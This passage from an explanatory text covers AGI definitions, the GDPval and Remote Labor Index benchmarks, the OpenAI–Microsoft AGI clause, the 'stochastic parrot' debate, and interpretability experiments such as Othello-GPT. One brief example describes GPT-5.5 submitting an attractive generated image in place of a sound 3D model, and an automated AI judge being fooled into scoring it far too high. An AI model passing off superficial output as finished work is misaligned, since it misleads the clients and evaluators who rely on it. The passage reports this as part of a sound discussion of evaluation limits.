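### Ability or actual use?

A system may be able to do work that nobody lets it do. Morris and colleagues would count the ability alone, and Nilsson also asked what machines could do. A definition that required machines to be doing most paid work would be easier to check against payrolls and sales, but it would make AGI depend on laws, habits and investment. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread.

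They also showed why an employer might gain little from a fast model. An expert took 404 minutes on the average GDPval task, while GPT-5 took between four and five. But an expert then needed 109 minutes to review the result. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so the expert would have to redo the other 61% of tasks, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task. The total is about 360 minutes, which reduces the speed advantage from 90-fold to about 12%.

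OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. A system could meet that definition while companies still employed people for most jobs. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less focused on AGI than the Charter.

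### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 come closest to measuring what the Charter describes, though neither is an official test for it.

For GDPval, OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, along with a reference answer for each. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to compile an investigator's report on an insurance claim.

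Other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled answers from the expert and an AI. Grok's answers occasionally included its name, so the comparison wasn't perfectly blind. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close or a matter of taste.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on projects that freelancers had mostly already completed for clients. Mazeika and colleagues paid an average of $41 for each past project, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects include redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care company and drawing up floor plans. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

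| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written for the test | 240, mostly past freelance projects |
| Range | 44 occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Typical output | Text, documents, spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Human comparison | Answer by an experienced professional | Work by a paid freelancer |
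| Score | Share of comparisons the AI wins or ties | Share of projects at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score in the original paper | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The GDPval scores come from 220 of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported the 84.9% in April 2026. In the July RLI results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, at 15.8%.

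Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from better testing conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a second AI that criticised the work before submission. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5's score was first given as 16.1%. If the model had failed all of the remaining 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of every other model.

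### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

If "most" means more than half, GPT-5.5 passes easily on GDPval and fails badly on the RLI, even though both tests have human judges compare the AI's work with a person's.

Better human workers probably don't explain why AI scores lower on the RLI than on GDPval. The RLI's freelancers had logged an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, a little over a year of full-time work, though some had presumably worked elsewhere too. GDPval's experts had far more documented experience. The RLI's pass mark isn't obviously stricter either, since a tie counts as a success on both tests.

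GDPval and the RLI differ more in their projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes the RLI's low scores to its longer projects and to the models' weakness with images, sound and video. The evidence for length is mixed. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer, but on the RLI their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't do some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

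The kind of output therefore looks like the better explanation. One RLI project asked for a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. An architect's client would need both the picture and the 3D model it was supposed to be based on, but the model was crude and misshapen.

The same example shows why it is risky to let AI judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. To catch the fake picture, it would have had to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, a kind of task that the models being graded also find difficult. Human judges have limits too. RLI evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all projects fail, and two people who each passed 2.5% of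 them at random would agree about 95% of the time. The high agreement rate is therefore little evidence that evaluators agree on borderline work.

Neither percentage measures what share of the economy a model could take over. GDPval's occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of American wages, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system outperforms humans at most work as measured by wages. The RLI leaves out physical labour and work with clients or in teams. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that it also leaves out projects whose results take a long time to judge. The index leans towards visual work because the evaluators must be able to inspect the results in a web browser.

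In both tests, the AI also gets a clear assignment and everything it needs, so the results are weak evidence that it is "highly autonomous". When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, which real employees have to do constantly. Brand and Burnham conclude that very high scores on these tests would suggest AI is an assistant for separate tasks rather than a replacement for whole jobs.

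In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general test around shares of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design and finance. Their test leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That is reasonable for predicting where AI will earn money first, but a definition of AGI that covers "most" economic work can't leave out whole industries because they are slow to buy AI.

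The newest models are stronger than those in the table. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as state of the art in professional work. But the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that the announcement gave no GDPval score, although OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era" at the launch.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. These tasks require a model to find context for itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of these successors, nor any of four other models, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Epoch is a single research group and not a typical employer, but its work is mostly digital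 and close to what these models do best, so the result counts against the view that they already outperform people at most work.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Conflicting tests for AGI are a bigger problem for two companies whose contract depends on the answer than for researchers. Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion and receiving rights to its technology. OpenAI later explained, in a public description of its structure, that Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the Charter's definition.

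This settled who would decide whether AGI had been reached, but not what test they would use. OpenAI stood to gain from a low bar, since declaring AGI would let it withhold its most valuable systems from Microsoft, its largest investor, which stood to gain from a high bar. The clause was also meant to serve a charitable purpose by keeping a very powerful technology under the control of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity.

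In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. Under the reported test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. The figure comes from press reporting, not the companies' public announcements.

A profit test is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", and it protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. But it is a poor definition of AGI, because a search engine's advertising business can earn $100 billion without being generally intelligent, while a machine that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The test also left room for argument, because someone would have to forecast the profits a system was "able" to generate.

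On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would now include models built after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would still stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

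The new terms took the final decision away from OpenAI, the company with the most to gain from an early declaration, and made the decision less important. OpenAI still had a reason to want a lenient panel, and Microsoft a strict one, because a positive verdict would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. A panel that relied on GDPval and one that relied on the RLI could easily have reached opposite verdicts on the same model.

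In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI as a trigger for ending the payments. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology made. A declaration of AGI could no longer end the payments early, so the companies did not have to agree on what AGI means. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, which gave OpenAI more freedom to work with other companies.

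### Musk's attempt to get a ruling

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, sued in California in February 2024, asking the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI under the earlier terms and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. If the court had agreed, Microsoft could have lost its rights to the model, so Musk had a commercial interest in a low threshold for AGI as well as his stated concern for OpenAI's mission.

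The claim would have been hard to defend under the Charter's definition. When Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later model, on GDPval in 2025, it had a win rate of only 12.5% against human experts. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the court had ruled on what AGI means. He sued again in federal court that August, but the central dispute there was whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to run it for the public good, which a court can decide without defining AGI.

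## What does the "stochastic parrot" argument say about language models?

Most definitions of AGI are based on a machine's performance. Some critics object that a language model can produce good text without understanding any of it, and they call such a model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The phrase dates from 2021, but most of the argument behind it comes from a 2020 paper.

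### Form, meaning and an octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, responded to claims that models such as Google's BERT "understood" language. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, began by separating form from meaning. Form is whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they wrote as a set of pairs:

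$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. For example, "Open the window!" might be paired with the speaker's wish for the listener to let in some air. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from the words, and a listener needs more than a knowledge of English to do this. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

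Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. They argued that a language model can't learn this relation because its training data contains only the expressions.

They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

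O handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it has noticed that these words occur in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail". B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

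Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a similar plea for help, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

### The 2021 paper

The "stochastic parrot" metaphor comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning".

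Most of the paper covers other problems with large language models, including their environmental harm and biased training data. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to suffer the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi. They also warned that text from the internet over-represents young people, rich countries and prejudiced views. GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

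The parrot passage explains why these flaws are dangerous. People are used to fluent text coming from someone who means it, so they tend to trust it. But the evidence about costs and biased data doesn't depend on the metaphor, so someone who thinks models understand language can still accept all of it.

The paper led to a dispute at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, ran the ethical AI team. (Mitchell signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell".) In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and said she would plan her departure if she didn't get one. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired. Google employees protested, and the news media covered the paper months before it was published.

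### The Chinese room and the dictionary

Bender and Koller drew on two older arguments. One was John Searle's 1980 thought experiment about a man who speaks no Chinese, alone in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for manipulating the characters to produce answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker. The man understands none of it, and Searle took this as a refutation of what he called strong AI. A common reply is that the whole system, including the books, understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and still not understand a word.

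In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols. The dictionary doesn't provide grounding, which is the connection between words and the things in the world that they are about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad's aims were narrower than Searle's. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning of their own, not whether a machine could understand. He was criticising programs built from symbols and explicit rules, and he thought combining them with neural networks might solve the problem.

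The octopus has Harnad's problem, since it sees only symbols. Bender and Koller's argument is easier to test than Searle's, because they predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, while Searle assumed that the man's answers were perfect.

### The argument in steps

Together, the 2020 and 2021 papers make roughly this argument:

1. A language model learns only from linguistic form.
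2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what speakers intend to communicate.
3. No system can learn that relation from form alone.
4. Therefore, a language model does not learn meaning.
5. If a system has not learned meaning, its words mean something only because readers supply the meaning.
6. Therefore, a language model's text has no meaning of its own, and the model is a stochastic parrot.

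Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, so a critic has to deny one of the other four.

| Reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to one another | 2, and partly 3 |
| Words inherit their reference from a community of speakers | 5 |
| Human feedback ties a model's training to facts | 1 |
| Models also learn from images, tools and checked answers | 1 |

Bender and Koller supported premise 3 with research on children. Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and infants learning English can pick up Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what a machine could learn from text containing far more words than any child hears.

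They also considered a result that would seem to contradict their conclusion, in which models trained on unpaired texts in two languages learn to translate as well as models trained on human translations. They suggested that this might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be true of translation, but a critic who responded this way to every success would no longer be making a prediction.

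### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Their example is a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. We can recognise each of these as a stamp, even though nobody learned the word by considering them all, because a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Some meaningful terms, such as "perpetual motion machine", can't refer to anything.

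Piantadosi and Hill think that models can learn such relations from text because people who had the concepts wrote the text. Similarly, a scientist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models capture everything humans mean by a word. They compare the octopus, which doesn't know what a coconut looks like, to a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O but still knows a good deal about water.

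Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be equally coherent, so something else must determine which one fits our world. On a mirror-image Earth, people's hearts would be on the other side and the word "left" would refer to what we call right. Its books could match ours word for word, so the relations between words can't determine which direction "left" refers to. The objection shows that meaning involves more than the relations between words, but those relations may still make up most of it, since a reader of those books could learn almost everything else about hearts.

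### Reference inherited from other speakers

A word's history could link it to what it refers to, even if its relations to other words do not. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask us to imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing. But when a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence to a friend, he says something about Giuseppe Peano, even though the sentence is all he has ever read about Peano and is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

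Luke never met Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. When he uses the name "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he learned it from other people whose use of it goes back to Peano. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended this view, known as externalism. Putnam observed that he could refer to beeches without being able to tell a beech from an elm, because he could rely on experts who knew the difference.

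A model trained on the sentence Luke read would get the name "Peano" with the same history, so the name might also refer to Peano when the model uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. The answer depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They describe Izzy, a man isolated from birth whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably wants to get out, whereas a critic can deny that a model wants or intends anything.

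Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller asked a different question, whether a model can learn the link between words and the world. A word can refer to something even if the system producing it has learned nothing. A library book about Peano refers to Peano without understanding mathematics. This reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that a model's words are meaningless, but little reason to think the model understands them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise treats any reference in a model as derived from people, whose dealings with the world shape their language and therefore the model's training data.

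### Feedback, images and checked answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that for something inside a system to represent the world, it must have a function that it can fail to perform. Some brain cells have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has made a mistake. Predicting the next token gives a model a function that concerns only text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training, adds another:

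1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. People rank the answers by standards such as truthfulness.
3. A second model learns to predict the rankings.
4. Developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well.

A false answer now counts as a failure because it doesn't match the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this can connect a model's internal states to the world, though they explicitly leave open whether the model understands anything.

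One weakness is that people can reward only what they believe to be true. If every rater thought that Peano proved Gödel's theorem, training would reward that mistake, so perhaps the function is to please raters. Developers now also train models on mathematics problems with known solutions and on programming tasks where a computer runs the code. This avoids some of the difficulty, since a program that crashes fails even if a rater likes how it looks.

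Bender and Koller partly anticipated this. They imagined a model trained on all the Java code published on GitHub, without ever seeing what any program did. They thought it would be absurd to ask this model to run a program, because nothing in its training data would connect the code to its results. Colleagues pointed out that published code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a system designed to recognise and interpret such tests would have "partial grounding". They also accepted that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with photos or records of successful conversations.

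Premise 1 was therefore true of GPT-2 but is false of today's leading models, which also learn from images, human ratings, and the results of searches and programs they run. By Bender and Koller's definition, these are no longer pure language models, so the 2020 argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. The Cybernetic Forests newsletter article *on flocks* uses the term "stochastic flocks" instead of the parrot metaphor for systems of AI agents.

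The extra training helps with some words more than others. Running programs may teach a model what a line of Java does, but not what a coconut is. Captioned photos would help with the coconut, since Bender and Koller objected that O, the octopus in their thought experiment, couldn't pick one out from a set of objects.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think images matter less than they seem to. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would associate the word "coconut" with the sight and weight of coconuts. But it would still learn only from records of people's contact with the world, just as a text model does. If such records can't connect a text model to the world, richer records may not connect this network to it either.

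### Bender's answers

In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender rejects the comparison. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, she agrees that people reuse phrases they have heard from others, but says they do so "because they're meaningful to us" and because they want to communicate something. This is a good answer to the claim that borrowing phrases makes a person a parrot, but it doesn't show that a model has no meanings of its own, which is the point in dispute.

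Her broader answer is that communication is something people do together. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) gave the example of a woman who wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. The friend says yes. When the woman concludes that her friend thinks she should take the umbrella, the friend replies that she didn't say that. Both know what "yes" means in English, but they still have to work out what the friend has committed herself to. On this view, photos and computer tools aren't enough, because they give a model more information about objects without making it a partner in a conversation.

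Bender and colleagues suggested in 2021 that one way to recognise communicative intent is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That question is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, but it is a poor test of understanding, because a company could accept legal responsibility for its chatbot's statements without changing the model.

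In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly that "AI" is a marketing term for a mixture of unrelated technologies, and that talk of thinking machines helps companies sell them. In a 2026 lecture, Bender added that comparing computers to brains gives machines too much credit and people too little. These are reasons to be careful with words like "understand", especially in advertising. But a company can profit from a true claim, so its motive doesn't settle whether a particular model understands a particular subject.

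Bender sometimes goes further than her argument supports. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports her saying that a language model's correct answers are correct "just by chance", like those of a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Random guessing on a test with four choices per question would average 25%, far below what the best models score. She may mean that training a model to predict text doesn't train it to be truthful. That is a fair criticism of prediction alone, but it doesn't apply to training that rewards a model only when its answer is correct.

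### Three senses of "understand"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the disagreement is about the word, which has at least three senses:

- **Reliable use:** the system uses words and answers questions correctly, including in unfamiliar situations.
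- **An internal model:** the system contains a representation of how the subject works and uses it to produce its answers.
- **Conscious grasp:** the system has the experience of seeing what something means.

Tides illustrate the difference between them. A printed table can reliably give the time of high water, but only for the dates and harbours it lists. A computer simulation of the sea, moon and sun has an internal model, so it can also predict high water for dates that no table lists. An oceanographer has an internal model too, and also knows what it is like to realise why the tide comes in.

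The parrot argument is mainly about internal models. Bender and colleagues deny that a language model bases its text on any model of the world or of the reader's mind. The argument also bears on whether language models can be used reliably, since the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment is supposed to fail sooner or later. It doesn't address conscious understanding. A system could meet Bender and Koller's definition of understanding by working out what people intend, without having any experiences. Searle, by contrast, denied that the man in the room understood Chinese, however good his answers were. Anyone who calls a model a parrot because it isn't conscious therefore needs another argument, such as Searle's.

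Most definitions of AGI require only that a system perform reliably. Under Google DeepMind's levels, for example, a stochastic parrot that did nearly every cognitive task as well as skilled adults would be a Competent AGI. The parrot argument is a reason to doubt that such a machine could exist, but if one did, it would still qualify under these definitions.

Researchers can investigate whether a language model has an internal model of a subject. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should study models' representations, and not rely on thought experiments alone, to settle whether models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

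## What do experiments show about whether language models understand?

The best-known search for an internal model used the board game Othello instead of English. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current position. A list of past moves doesn't show that position directly, because a disc that was placed as black may have changed colour several times since.

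### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million of these lists, taken from games of random legal moves. Each square was a word in the model's vocabulary, and the model was given no rules or picture of a board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

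Memorising games can't explain how the model chooses legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games it had never seen, this copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the numbers inside a network, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probe alone could not explain the low error rate.

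A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the numbers inside the model until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the model continue. The model's predictions were then legal on the altered board, even where they would break the rules on the real one, as expected if the model used its internal board to choose moves. The predictions also followed the altered board when the researchers created positions that no legal game can reach. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because no training game could have contained those positions.

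Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe to read the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the labels swap every turn. When the researchers looked for "mine" and "yours", a much simpler probe was right up to 99.6% of the time. They could then edit the network's record of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers at each layer.

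| Edit to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li: change one disc, reachable position | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: change one disc, unreachable position | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An error here is a predicted move that is illegal on the altered board, or a legal one that the model missed.

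The internal board explains only part of how the model chooses its moves. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer of the network than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model also uses shortcuts, because most squares are full by then and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Edits to the internal board still changed the model's moves late in the game, so the shortcuts seem to work alongside the board.

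Later work has mostly supported the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure that several studies agree on, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

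Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the idea that predicting the next token can produce only a list of surface patterns. But Othello is an easy case, because the moves completely determine the board and 20 million error-free games are almost ideal data. Text about coconuts contains much less information about coconuts, and some of it is false. A board position also isn't what Bender and Koller meant by meaning. Their octopus could keep perfect track of an Othello game sent through its cable without any idea that two people were playing a game.

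### Tracing steps inside Claude

Othello-GPT was a toy built for research. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single artificial neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they graphed which features raised the activity of which others. Because the substitute only approximates Claude, they tested the graph by suppressing or boosting the same features in Claude itself.

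One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it could have done by remembering a similar sentence. The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a stored sentence about Dallas would not have produced. The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude again used a shortcut alongside a more general method.

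Another experiment examined how Claude writes rhymes. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Claude produces one token at a time, but features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" changed the final word, but only when done at the line break.

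These findings show that the mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to publish successes, and they say even those capture a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

A July 2026 follow-up from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the human brain, where people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the circuits that keep them upright. Neuroscientists and philosophers sometimes call the describable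 part "consciously accessible". The finding goes beyond the Dallas case because it concerns how the model organises its processing in general. It bears on whether Claude has internal models it can use flexibly, but leaves open whether Claude experiences anything, since a system could have access to information in this sense without feeling anything.

### Correct definitions, failed applications

Other experiments found models that could define a concept but not apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes its name from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress the Russian empress. It tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models first had to define a concept. If they defined it correctly, they then had to sort examples from non-examples, write their own example and edit a text so that it fitted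 or broke the definition.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Their average failure rates when applying the concepts were 55% for sorting and 40% each for writing and editing. The sorting figure uses a scale on which guessing counts as 100%, so the models sorted a little over 70% of the examples correctly, which is well above chance but poor for anyone who has just given a correct definition.

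The finding matters most for exams. An examiner who asks a student to define a haiku doesn't usually need to test the student on fifty poems as well, because people who know the definition can generally recognise one. If a model can recite the definition and then fail in ways that people rarely do, its answer is weak evidence that it understands the concept. McCarthy's point about digit span, which tests memory for strings of numbers, therefore also applies to tests of concepts.

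People can also define concepts they can't use. Many economics students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own) but fail to find one in a simple game. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models' understanding was patchy than that they had none. Testers can ask for more than a definition, and the potemkin researchers tried this by crediting a model with a concept only after it had also applied the concept correctly several times.

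### Orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits accurately has learned the physics behind them. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

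The researchers trained a network on the paths of simulated planets. They then gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting forces, and observed how it extrapolated, rather than using a probe to look for the law. Many force laws fit a few examples, so the law that the network's predictions follow shows which kinds of law its earlier training favors. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces correctly.

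The network predicted the paths very well but the forces poorly. When the researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, the best fit was a law that made no physical sense.

Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence of an internal model of the cause, but it can still be evidence of some other useful model. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, and people still credit him with understanding something about orbits. The more serious problem is that a network that has learned only the paths will be less useful to someone who wants to know what would happen if a planet were twice as heavy. The same study found that models that did better on this kind of test also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the same underlying world.

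The orbit result and the Othello-GPT result are consistent. A network needs to represent much of the board to predict legal moves in Othello, but it can predict a planet's next position from its last few without calculating a force.

### Apple's puzzles and the reply

The most public dispute was over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In this paper, Apple researchers gave puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves.

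As the puzzles grew, the models' accuracy dropped to zero. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest versions. Giving them the correct procedure barely helped, even though they then only had to follow it.

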